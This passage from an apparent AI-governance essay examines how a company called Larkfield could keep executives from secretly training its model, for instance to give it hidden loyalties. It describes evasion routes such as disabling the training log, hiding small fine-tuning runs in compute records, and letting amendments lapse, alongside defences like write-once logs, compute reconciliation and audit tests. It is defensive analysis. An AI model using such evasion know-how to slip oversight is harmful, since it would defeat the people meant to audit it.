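The friendly trust then consents to an amendment that lets one person approve "urgent" changes. The amendment still needs two thirds of the outside votes. At the initial shareholdings it cannot pass without both the investors and the partners, so either group can stop it. If both agree, perhaps because Larkfield is losing customers to a faster rival, the amendment passes lawfully. Employees would have three months to object before the vote and another six before the amendment took effect, but they could not block it.

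Changes to the Methods Standard are more vulnerable because they involve no stockholder vote. A trust that wants to help the founders can let the 21 days pass. Larkfield can reduce this risk by letting the auditor, or holders of 5% of the outside votes, refer any change to the interpreter within the same period. The interpreter can reject a change that conflicts with the principle. A change that weakens the checks without clearly breaking the principle would still go through, and publication would only expose it.

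The design may fail to detect a trust that objects to bad amendments but never checks the records. Such a trust would look independent in public while its approver accepted whatever executives submitted. The auditor should therefore report how many requests the approver examined, questioned and refused. A year without a refusal is a good reason to inspect some of the approvals, though it does not prove neglect. The trust hires the auditor, so the interpreter's panel must agree before the trust can dismiss the auditor.

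### If executives control the systems

All these provisions could fail if executives control the computers that are supposed to enforce them. A chief executive with full administrative access might disable the log, train the model, and turn the log back on. The charter would forbid this, but the trust could not object to something it never learned about. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, which is a serious objection to the whole design.

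Larkfield has to turn some of its legal rules into technical ones. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" control of the training pipeline, which means checking every access request, including those from executives. At Larkfield, no single account can start a training run, alter data and approve the result. The log goes straight to write-once storage that the trust controls, and the trust alone holds the second deployment key. An executive who tried to disable the log would leave a gap that the trust could see.

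The company that rents Larkfield its computers can provide another check by sending its usage records straight to the auditor. If it billed for 100 million chip-hours and the log accounted for only 92 million, the auditor would ask about the rest. This would catch a large secret run more easily than a small one, because fine-tuning can take so little computing power that it goes unnoticed among ordinary tests and failed experiments. The provider is also a strategic partner that holds all or part of a 24% block of Larkfield's votes, so the auditor should occasionally verify its figures too.

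The auditor can test the controls by trying to break them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that a data filter should catch, to see whether anyone has compromised the filter. Larkfield's auditor could test people and permissions in a similar way, by submitting an unauthorised change to a harmless test model and then trying to erase the log entry. At least one test each year should use the chief executive's own account. If that account can change the model or the log without anyone else's approval, executives can evade the policy no matter how many votes it takes to amend the charter.

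These controls slow the work and cost money, and they depend on a few people at the trust who could make mistakes or misuse their access. They also don't protect against a conspiracy between the founders and the trust's technical staff. Larkfield should install them before it asks stockholders to approve the charter clause. After the vote, the founders will have less reason to give up access, and the trust would have to sue for controls it could have obtained as a condition of agreeing to serve.
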